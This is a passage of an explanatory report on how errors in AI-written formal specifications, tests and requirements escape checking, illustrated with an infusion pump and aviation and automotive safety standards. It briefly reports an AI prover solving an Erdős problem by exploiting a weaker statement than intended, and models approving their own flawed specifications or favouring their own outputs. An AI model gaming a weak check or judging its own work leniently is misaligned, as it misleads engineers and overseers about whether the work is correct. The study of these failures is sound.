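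Defects can make a problem too hard as well as too easy. The researchers picked 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), a separate study of one of the same collections, compared the English and Lean versions of 488 competition problems. It found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove. It also showed that AI can overestimate the quality of AI translations. The study tested Herald, a model that translates English problems into Lean, with up to 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge that uses language models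 passed about 97% of Herald's translations, while people who examined them accepted about 66%.

When Herald had one attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than people, accepting about 50% of the translations while people accepted about 57%. The large gap appeared only when Herald had many attempts, probably because each extra attempt gives a flawed translation another chance to be accepted, so the process selects for errors the judge fails to detect. The same could happen when an engineer has an AI system redraft a formal specification until an automated reviewer approves it.

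### False statements and correct answers to the wrong question

Proof attempts are good at exposing false statements. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) used Claude to help translate a large part of statistical learning theory into about 30,000 lines of Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI checking its own work. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the height of the rectangle, but this curve could also rise above it.

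In all three cases, the AI agent kept failing to complete the proof and proposed bigger and bigger changes to the proof's structure. A person, not the agent, eventually found that the statement was false by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now recommend rechecking the statement when a proof repeatedly fails.

Lean can't detect that a true statement answers the wrong question. Erdős Problem 728, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be. Without further limits this is trivial, because if a and b both equal n, the two products are identical and the gap is n. In the interesting version, a and b must be smaller than n by some fixed proportion, and the goal is to find gaps comparable to the logarithm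 of n.

In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and an AI system called Aristotle had formalized it. The proof was valid, but it settled only one reading of the problem, and the problem's website did not make clear what Erdős had meant. Readers on the website's forum discussed what he had probably meant and agreed that the result was partial. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they had identified, and Aristotle produced a proof of that version on 6 January.

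Nothing in the first proof could have revealed the misunderstanding. Other people found it because they knew the subject, cared about the answer and asked what the question was for. The attention that a solution to an Erdős problem attracts also helped.

Experts can disagree about whether an error in a formal statement mattered. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle solved another problem, number 124, by exploiting a weaker version than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement included an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof did not use it.

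### How far the lessons from mathematics apply to software

Formal statements work well when people write and check them before anyone has a solution. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only minor technical changes. The collection's existing statements were also used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Neither solution could have influenced what its statement required. For software, this is a reason to write the specification before the code and to hide the code from the model that writes the specification, although Wang and colleagues' results show that the proof then becomes harder to complete.

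Verification also exposes some specification errors, contrary to the simplest version of the escape-rate model. If a specification is too strict, correct code fails verification and someone has to find out why. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite industrial projects in which specification defects made up a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts.

A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. When this happens with an open problem, mathematicians become suspicious, because a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades suddenly has a three-line proof. Engineers verifying a pump controller already believe the code is correct and expect the proof to succeed, so when it succeeds on the first attempt, they have no reason to check whether the specification is missing a rule about small bubbles.

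## AI-written tests and errors shared with the specification

Most teams test their software instead of proving it correct, and AI systems now write many of the tests. If a test's expected result is wrong in the same way as the program's output, the test passes and the fault goes undetected. An AI system can take a wrong expected result from faulty code or a faulty specification.

### Two sources of a wrong expected result

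Suppose the infusion pump's specification correctly sets the bubble threshold at 100 microlitres, but the code contains 1,000. An engineer gives an AI system the code and asks for tests. Because the code compares the bubble's volume with 1,000, the system writes a test that expects the pump to keep running when a 150-microlitre bubble passes the sensor. The test passes. If someone later corrects the code to 100, the test fails, and the engineer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. Requirement 1 shows that the test is wrong, but the engineer may not think to check it.

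Now suppose the code follows the specification exactly, but the specification lacks the limit on cumulative air. The AI system writes its tests from the specification without seeing the code. It may not test a long run of small bubbles. Even if it writes a test that sends thirteen bubbles of 80 microlitres through the sensor at one-minute intervals, it has to take the expected result from requirement 2. Under that requirement the pump keeps infusing, so the test records the dangerous behaviour as correct.

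| Source of the expected result | Code has 1,000, specification has 100 | Specification lacks the cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Test passes | Test passes |
| The specification | Test fails, exposing the fault | Test passes |
| Someone who knows what the hospital needs | Test fails, exposing the fault | Test fails if it includes a run of small bubbles |

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, treats even a single expected output as a small formal specification. Like any other specification, it therefore needs validating.

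### Whether AI-written tests follow the code or the intent

Researchers had evidence by 2024 that models tend to judge a test's expected result by what the code does. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four language models tests for code from 24 Java projects, some of it correct and some with a planted fault, and asked whether the expected results were right. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the right results when the code was correct but only 47% when it was faulty. In one case, a model rejected a right answer because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern.

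A later revision of the paper added GPT-5-mini, which accepted 92% of the right results with correct code and 65% with faulty code. It did better than GPT-4o-mini in both conditions, but faulty code lowered its score by 27 percentage points, compared with 14 for the older model.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example based on a real Java bug. A method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but the faulty version could also require them to be the same type of object. A model shown the correct code wrote a test requiring "abc" to equal "abc" stored as another type, but when shown the faulty code, it wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal.

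AI-written tests detect more faults when the model writing them can't see the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models solve programming exercises and collected solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. They excluded solutions that failed more than half of the exercise's own tests. From the rest, they kept the solution with the least obvious fault for each exercise. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

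Models that wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. When they wrote the tests in a new conversation with only the task description, they detected about 25%, and all five models improved. Models that saw the code made little use of the description, which raised detection by only about two percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap, although asking for checks led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write nearly twice as many tests.

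In the escape-rate model, 28% of specification errors escape. For code errors, the figure would be 24% if testing caught only 14% of them, and 21% if it caught 25%. Testing should catch a larger share of all the code errors in a project, though, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied real projects instead of exercises. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. The model saw the code before and after the change, but never the correct version of the changed code. The researchers used only faults that the project's existing tests had missed and that a language model had detected when it could see the correct code.

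| Result on the faulty code | Result on the correct code | What the test does | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Enforces the fault | 8–17% |
| Fail | Pass | Reveals the fault | 2–5% |
| Pass | Pass | Cannot tell the two versions apart | 41–70% |
| Fail | Fail | Has some other problem | 16–37% |

Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered tests that revealed it by at least 3.5 to 1 in every project. One reason is that many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues could count such tests only because they kept those that still failed after the model's last attempt to revise them. A stronger model would probably write more tests that reveal faults, but a tool with the same rule would discard those too.

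After the researchers replayed up to 49 later changes to each library, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. The faults were artificial, so the exact percentages may not apply to the mistakes programmers make.

None of these experiments put a wrong rule into the task description. The 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues comes closest, because it repeated one set of exercises with vaguer or incomplete descriptions. Tests written from these still detected 11–14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. But the exercises were basic Python problems, and a model that has seen many of them can often guess what is missing. It would have more trouble guessing a hospital's limit on air over 15 minutes. A wrong number in a specification is even harder for a model to catch, because it looks intentional.

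### Untested conditions and code coverage

A test plan whose expected results are all correct can still miss a fault if it omits the condition that triggers the fault. For example, the engineers who tested the Airbus A330's angle-of-attack algorithm never sent it a second false value just as the 1.2-second pause ended.

AI-written tests often have this problem. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) examined faults that working tests missed, and attributed about 75% of them to the lack of an input that would trigger the fault. The models were older and the tests covered small pieces of code, so the figure may not hold for current models or for the test plan of a whole device. The study by Charoosaei and colleagues provides more recent evidence of a similar weakness, since some of its tests could not tell the two versions apart.

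Many teams judge their tests by code coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur. The only relevant decision in the pump's code is whether a bubble measures at least 100 microlitres. The test plan's bubbles of 80, 100 and 150 microlitres run every line that handles air and produce both outcomes, so coverage of that code is 100%. Adding a test with a run of thirteen small bubbles would not raise the figure. Coverage tools measure only existing code, so they cannot report that the code to add up the bubbles is missing.

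Coverage is also a poor guide to faults in existing code, because a line counts as covered even if the test doesn't check its result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) notes that tests can reach 100% line coverage without checking anything meaningful about the program's behaviour. In the experiment where models detected 14% or 25% of the faults, their tests ran about 95–99% of the lines in both cases.

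Zhao and colleagues compared 13 model configurations on 318 methods with real bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, configurations with higher branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Coverage was a poor predictor of whether the tests would detect the bug when the models wrote them from the buggy code.

Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If it changes the pump's threshold from 100 to 90, the tests with 80, 100 and 150 microlitres all still pass, so the team knows to add a test with a 95-microlitre bubble. However, no small change to a single threshold will show that the pump needs a running total. Zhao and colleagues add that mutation testing must start with a set of tests that all pass, which excludes any test that has just exposed a bug.

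### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

N-version programming is another way to guard against a faulty program. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification, then run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, describe how the experiment worked:

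1. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program in Pascal from one specification, without communicating with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming threat, and had to evaluate 15 geometric conditions.
2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main experiment. All 27 did.
3. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs. They compared its 241 bits of output with those of a reference program and counted any difference as a failure.
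4. From the programs' individual failure rates, they calculated how often two or more should fail on the same input if failures were independent. For example, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on about one input in a million.

The programs failed together significantly more often than this calculation predicted. Programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

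This is evidence of correlated coding errors. The experiment could not detect an error in the specification, because the reference program implemented the same specification. If one of the 15 conditions had been wrong for the defence system's purpose, every correct program would have matched the reference, and Knight and Leveson would have recorded no failures from it. Similarly, if 27 teams wrote pump controllers from the two requirements about air, all 27 controllers would vote to keep the pump running as the small bubbles added up.

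### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Forty-eight produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three that followed the majority. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed on an average of about 416 inputs (calculated from the published averages), which is worse than the average single program. In each of those groups, at least two members had probably made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

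Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the boundary between coding errors and specification errors is less sharp than the 1986 experiment might suggest. Ambiguity is easier to detect by comparing the programs than a missing rule is, though, because some programmers will probably read an ambiguous sentence correctly and their programs' results will differ from the rest. A missing rule may not cause any differences.

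Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have produced. Contest problems have precise descriptions, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of these shared failures.

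### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Two closely related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among three wrong options. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to agree more on their mistakes.

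On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. A team that uses several models to review a specification may therefore learn more from reading the objections of one dissenting model than from counting votes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models that judged whether statements were true. The average correlation for the models' written answers was 0.25, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models make exactly the same errors.

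The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, against 9.8% for the same family), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. The correlations come from judgements about fixed statements rather than reviews of software, so they are only a rough guide for the calculation below.

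### How correlation reduces the value of a second checker

Suppose one checker misses a share p₁ of errors and another misses a share p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives the share that both miss:

Share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of errors that both checkers would miss if they were independent, and the second is the share added by correlation. If each checker misses 20% of errors, the share both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

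| Correlation | Errors both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

For two equally good checkers, the last column equals (1 − p)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.25 removes a quarter of the second checker's value. A second checker that catches 60% of what the first missed is still worth having.

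A second checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence. If it misses 10% of errors and its misses have a correlation of 0.36 with the first checker's, 6.3% of errors get past both checkers. If it misses 20% with a correlation of 0.25, 8% get past both. A team choosing a second model would therefore be unwise to pick a less accurate one just because another company made it.

A shared specification creates correlation even between otherwise independent checkers. Suppose a program has 100 faults, ten of them copied from the specification. Two checkers compare the program with that specification, so both miss those ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90, independently of the other checker. Each checker therefore misses 20 faults, and both miss 11.1 of the same faults on average, compared with four if all their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.44.

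A third checker of the same kind would lower the number of remaining faults from 11.1 to 10.1, and adding more such checkers could never bring it below ten. With a nurse who knows how infusions go wrong as the third checker instead, the number would fall from 11.1 to 7.8, even if the nurse caught only 30% of the remaining faults, including those copied from the specification.

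## Ways to check a specification and what safety rules require

A nurse who knows how infusions go wrong can find errors that even many specification-based checks will miss, but a nurse has little time and probably doesn't read formal logic. Some techniques use that time better by turning a specification into a few concrete questions. Others leave the checking to a program, which takes less human effort but limits the errors they can find.

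### Concrete examples shown to users

People often find one example easier to judge than a general rule. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft that uses examples to settle ambiguous requests:

1. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
2. TiCoder picks tests on which the candidates give different results.
3. The user marks each expected result as right, wrong or undefined.
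4. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answers.

Suppose the user asks for the elements that two lists share. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidates return [2, 2] and others return [2]. By rejecting [2, 2], the user establishes that the result should contain no repeats, without having to think of that rule or write it down.

The evidence comes from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues' *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written Python code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it, and the work took less mental effort. This is a large effect for a technique that takes so little effort to use. But the study was small, and it used short benchmark functions whose purpose any programmer could understand.

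TiCoder generates questions about points on which the candidates disagree, so the user never sees a question about a rule that every candidate lacks. The user also has to know the right answer, and a programmer with no clinical training might approve an example in which a pump keeps running through a stream of small bubbles.

### Faults that a good specification should reject

An AI-written specification can be correct but too weak to expose a faulty program. Lahiri's survey describes a 2024 experiment in which language models wrote postconditions for functions in large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs. The postconditions caught one in eight bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from how programs run. Adding the postconditions as an extra check on code would lower the code escape rate in the earlier model from 5.6% to 4.9%, if their misses were independent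 of the other checks. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker models in the experiment, so current models may catch more.

Engineers can measure how weak a specification is before they have any code. They take tests with known right answers, change each answer to a wrong one, and count the share of wrong answers that the specification rejects. For example, if they change the expected output of a sorting test to [0, 0, 0], a specification that requires only the right order and length will accept it.

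This method has found errors that experts missed. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The automated check exposed this, and the corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. Across the evaluation, the check found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste mistakes.

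An engineer can't tell from a score what to fix. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. An AI-written specification for it passed the verifier but was too loose about lowercase letters, placed no limits on the result for any other input, and excluded valid inputs such as "+". It scored 0.36, while an exact specification scored 0.94. A specification with no content still scored 0.09, because the verifier failed on one of the altered programs for an unrelated reason.

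The choice of wrong answers also matters. Yang and colleagues first made as many as five mechanical changes to each working program. When those were not enough, they used a language model to introduce subtler mistakes, such as a swapped variable. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose wrong outputs directly, concentrating on boundaries and unusual cases. But some functions have several right answers, and *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out that a change may then turn one right answer into another. For example, if a pump may stop at any time within a second, changing its stopping time from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds does not create a fault.

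A more serious weakness is that these methods depend on a source of right answers. *SpecRL* treats any output that differs from the existing program's as wrong. If the program lacks a rule, *SpecRL* will count behaviour that obeys the rule as a fault.

### Both techniques applied to the infusion pump

The pump's draft specification requires the pump to stop for a single bubble of 100 microlitres or more and to keep running otherwise. An engineer could seed faults by reversing the result that the draft prescribes in each of three situations.

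| Bubbles | Result under the draft | Seeded fault | Does the draft reject the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 80 microlitres | Pump keeps running | Pump stops | Yes |
| One of 150 microlitres | Pump stops | Pump keeps running | Yes |
| Thirteen of 80 microlitres, one a minute | Pump keeps running | Pump stops at the thirteenth | Yes |

The draft gets a perfect score, partly because it forbids the last "fault", which is the behaviour the hospital needs. The method would reveal the missing limit only if a nurse supplied the expected results. The nurse would say that the pump should stop at the thirteenth bubble, and the engineer would see that this conflicts with the draft.

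Examples chosen because candidate programs behave differently on them can reveal the limit with less help, depending on what the programs were written from. If a model writes ten controllers from the draft specification, all ten should keep the pump running through the small bubbles, so the tool will have no difference to ask about. If the model works from the engineer's original request for a pump that stops when there is air in the line, one or two controllers might add up the bubbles. The tool could then find the stream of thirteen bubbles, on which the controllers differ, and ask the nurse whether the pump should still be running.

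Let q be the share of controllers that include a cumulative limit. If a model writes k controllers independently, the chance that at least one includes the limit is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 5%, that chance is 40% with ten controllers and 92% with fifty. The real chances would be lower because programs from one model tend to have the same gaps, and if the model never includes the limit, more controllers will not help. Even so, generating many controllers can reveal the missing rule before anyone on the team has thought of it.

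### Searches for counterexamples

A counterexample to a specification is a case that the specification wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. *Verus-SpecGym* takes many of its counterexamples from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors test one another's solutions with inputs meant to make them fail. AI agents wrote formal specifications for 581 contest problems, and the evaluation tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs.

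For example, suppose a function must return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, but its specification requires only that the number appear at the position returned. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, this specification would accept position 3 as well as the right answer, position 1 (counting from zero). Testing the specification with only right answers would never reveal this flaw.

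When the evaluation used only valid inputs and correct outputs, 77% of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered that to 58%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 59% to 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, fell from 82% to 78%. A team that tries only the examples it expects to work will therefore overestimate the quality of its specifications.

GPT-5.3 Codex sometimes wrote a wrong specification for a problem it could solve in code. When asked for a Python program, it solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification and each input had only one right answer.

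Competitors could construct all these counterexamples because Codeforces already had a way to tell which inputs were valid and which answers were right. A solver can find counterexamples for the pump only if someone has stated a limit to search against. If the hazard analysis limits total air, the solver can quickly find thirteen small bubbles that meet both requirements but together exceed that limit.

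### Regenerating the code from the specification

Another test is to have an agent that has never seen the program rebuild it from the specification. Any detail that the agent gets wrong may be missing from the specification. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) tried this in *AfterVibe* on 72 changes that developers at a technology company had made with an AI assistant. For each change, one model wrote a specification from the accepted code and the developer's conversation with the assistant. A fresh agent then rebuilt the change from the specification alone.

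The researchers scored each rebuilt change out of six. Tests from the original session counted for three points, a list of required behaviours for two, and a language model's overall judgement for one. The average score was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the agent had only the summary the developer wrote for reviewers. Just over half of the rebuilt changes passed all three checks.

One change involved a tool that deletes leftover records. The specification distinguished between failing to read a record and failing to delete it, but the developer's summary did not. The agent that worked from the summary treated the two failures as one and met three of the twelve required behaviours, while the agent with the full specification met all twelve.

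For the specifications that scored less than six, a model revised the text up to three times and kept the best version. This raised the overall average to 5.74. Some of the gain could be luck, because keeping the best of several attempts can only raise a score, and repeated attempts from the same specification varied. But 26 of the 31 revised specifications improved.

The checks often failed to detect missing code. When the researchers removed about half of each correct change, the list of behaviours still passed the incomplete code 47% of the time, and the tests passed it 42% of the time. A high score is therefore less reassuring for a safety-critical system, where a single missing function can matter.

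A rebuilt program can reveal only differences between the specification and the accepted code. If an engineer applied the method to a finished pump controller that had no cumulative limit, both the specification and the rebuilt controller would lack the limit, and the pump could still score six out of six.

### Comparing separate drafts

A team can also have several people or models independently write requirements from the same request, then look for rules that appear in only some of the drafts. If only one of ten drafts for the pump includes a cumulative limit, the team should ask the hospital about it rather than discard it by majority vote.

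The technique cannot find rules that every draft leaves out. Paltenghi and Chandra have some related evidence. Their agents rebuilt each change three times, and they measured how much of the text matched between two rebuilt versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs in which both versions succeeded averaged 0.89, pairs in which both failed averaged 0.86, and unrelated changes averaged 0.18. They conclude that a vague specification leads independent agents to the same wrong solution.

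That is plausible, since models often share errors, but the similarity of the text is not strong evidence for it. Pairs in which one version succeeded and the other failed had an average similarity of 0.84, so two programs can look alike and still behave differently. The figures also concern code written from one specification, not separate drafts of the requirements. Drafts by people with different jobs would probably differ more, and in more useful ways, because a nurse, a pump mechanic and a programmer would each worry about different failures.

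### Early prototypes

Building a prototype early lets people react to behaviour instead of a written specification. This can work well, as in the currency task, where many people became suspicious only after they saw the plan carried out. But a prototype can also look right when it isn't.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three models build interactive tools for business questions, such as how profit would change if marketing spending rose in one region and fell in another. The models produced no working tool in 17–45% of cases. Of the tools that did work, up to 77.5% misrepresented the user's objective and up to 58.2% dropped or changed a constraint, depending on the model. The sliders in these tools still moved and the charts updated, so the researchers found the errors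 only by reading the code line by line.

The researchers then had the models write a short structured specification of each question before building anything. About 52% of these specifications were correct, and targeted repairs raised the share to 80%. Errors were easier to repair because each belonged to a named part of the specification, such as the objective or a constraint.

The study supports reading a specification alongside a prototype, but it doesn't show how many errors users would have found by trying the prototypes. A business analyst might notice at once that a tool ignored a spending limit. It would be harder to notice that an infusion pump's air limit had been dropped, because the prototype would behave normally until someone sent a long enough series of small bubbles through it.

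### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every requirement as often as the team likes. The best evidence on how well this works is a September 2026 benchmark by Shefa and colleagues. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on the defects in 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Ten models then each assessed every requirement 100 times against the same quality criteria.

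| Model | Defects found (median) | False alarms among sound items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | About 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% |

The paper's summary attributes the 47% figure to the best Anthropic model, but the detailed results attribute it to GPT-5. If the earlier calculation used Claude Opus 4.7's 33% as the review rate instead of 47%, the share of specification errors that go undetected would rise from 37% to 47%.

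Claude Opus 4.7 missed two-thirds of the defects but wrongly flagged only one in nine sound items. About half of its warnings were still false, because sound items outnumbered defects by almost three to one. It found none of the unnecessary requirements, and it typically missed 89% of the requirements that misrepresented the need behind them. It missed half of the ambiguous requirements, whose defect is visible in the wording.

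Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5, for example, did not outperform GPT-5. On a second set of 20 requirements, which engineering students had written in a hurry, GPT-5 found 61% of the defects and Claude Opus 4.7 found 35%. The models had a simple prompt and no examples, and stronger models have come out since, so a well-designed AI reviewer could do better today. But the benchmark assessed each requirement separately, so it did not measure whether a model would notice a missing requirement.

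Models made the opposite mistake when they reviewed code, rejecting correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to judge whether each program met its description without running it. With a plain yes-or-no prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct programs in one collection and 58.5% in another. It accepted only 2.4% and 6.6% of the faulty ones, respectively.

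Asking models for more detailed answers often made them stricter. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in the first collection. When it also had to explain its objections and propose a repair, it rejected 73%, and it no longer accepted any of the faulty programs. Some rejections may have been reasonable responses to vague task descriptions, since the study treated the benchmark's own solutions as correct. All five models tested are now old.

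The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so they don't prove that AI reviewers are strict with code and lenient with requirements. A difference in the task could explain the pattern, though. A code reviewer can reject a program for breaking a requirement that the description does not contain, and 14% of the wrong rejections did this. That is an error in code review, but a specification reviewer needs suggestions of missing requirements. If a model rejected the pump's code for not adding up small bubbles, the programmer would be wrong to dismiss the objection just because the specification didn't mention them. The team could save such objections as questions for the hospital.

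As a safeguard for code, Jin and Chen also propose running both the original program and the model's proposed repair on tests to judge whether the objection was justified. A team can't test a prose requirement this way.

A model is a poor choice to judge its own draft. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Jin and Chen, discussing earlier research, note that models acting as judges may also rate outputs that resemble their own above those that best do the task. This would be dangerous if a model had to choose between its own tidy draft and a nurse's clumsier one that included the air limit.

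### Aviation rules

Safety standards set out who must find the errors that these techniques miss. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit for certification. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety.

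Engineers derive the software's high-level requirements from the requirements for the aircraft system around it. Reviewers then check, among other things, that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and contain accurate algorithms. At levels A and B, these three checks require independence, meaning someone other than the author must make them. The standard predates AI drafting and doesn't settle who the author is when a model writes a requirement and an engineer edits it. On a cautious reading, that engineer should not also be the independent reviewer.

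This review gives people something to compare the software requirements with. If the pump were aircraft equipment and its system requirements included the cumulative air limit, a reviewer could see that the software requirements had omitted it. If the system requirements also lacked the limit, the comparison would not reveal the omission. Engineers are meant to catch that error earlier, when they validate that the system requirements are correct and complete under a companion standard, ARP4754.

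DO-178C also requires engineers to submit for safety assessment any software requirement that doesn't trace directly to a system requirement. This is a good defence against requirements that an AI system invents, but if the AI omits a requirement, engineers have nothing to submit.

The standard treats AI drafting and AI reviewing very differently. A team must qualify a tool, meaning that it must collect evidence that the tool is dependable, if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 sets out how to do this at five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. Applied to AI systems, the rules would work roughly as follows:

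| Use of the AI system | Qualification |
|---|---|
| It drafts requirements, and people carry out every required review | None |
| It carries out a required review, and nobody checks the result | Level 5 |
| It carries out a review, and the team also drops other checks because of it | Level 4 for software at levels A and B |
| It writes level A code that nobody verifies | Level 1 |

Under the standard, an AI system can therefore draft requirements for the most critical software without any evidence that it drafts them well, as long as people review its work. The reviewers are responsible for catching its errors, but the standard doesn't require anyone to measure how many they find.

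Even at level 5, a team using an AI reviewer would have to show that the tool meets its stated requirements in the setting where the team uses it. In 100 identical runs of Shefa and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the defects. A team would struggle to write a useful requirement that a tool with results that variable could reliably meet.

### Automotive rules

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a team that uses a software tool to assess whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the team must also assess how confident it is that it would prevent or detect the malfunction and its effects.

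An AI system that drafts safety requirements can introduce errors, so its classification depends on how confident the team is that those errors will be detected. If confidence is high, the tool gets the lowest of three classifications and needs no qualification. Medium or low confidence means a higher classification, and the team then has to qualify the tool by methods that depend on how dangerous a failure would be.

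A team could argue that it has high confidence because engineers inspect every AI-drafted requirement. ISO 26262 sets no minimum detection rate, so whether to accept this argument is a matter of judgement. It is hard to accept based on an ordinary review alone, because teams of professionals in the inspection experiments found only 21–38% of the known requirements errors. A team that wants to rely on this argument could plant errors in a draft and measure how many its reviewers find.

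The standard also requires an independent review earlier, of the hazard analysis. The reviewer must be from outside the responsible department, have separate management and have no stake in releasing the product. Later, engineers validate the safety goals in the complete vehicle. The reviewer or the engineers can find a requirement that everyone else forgot if they know enough about the hazard to think of it.

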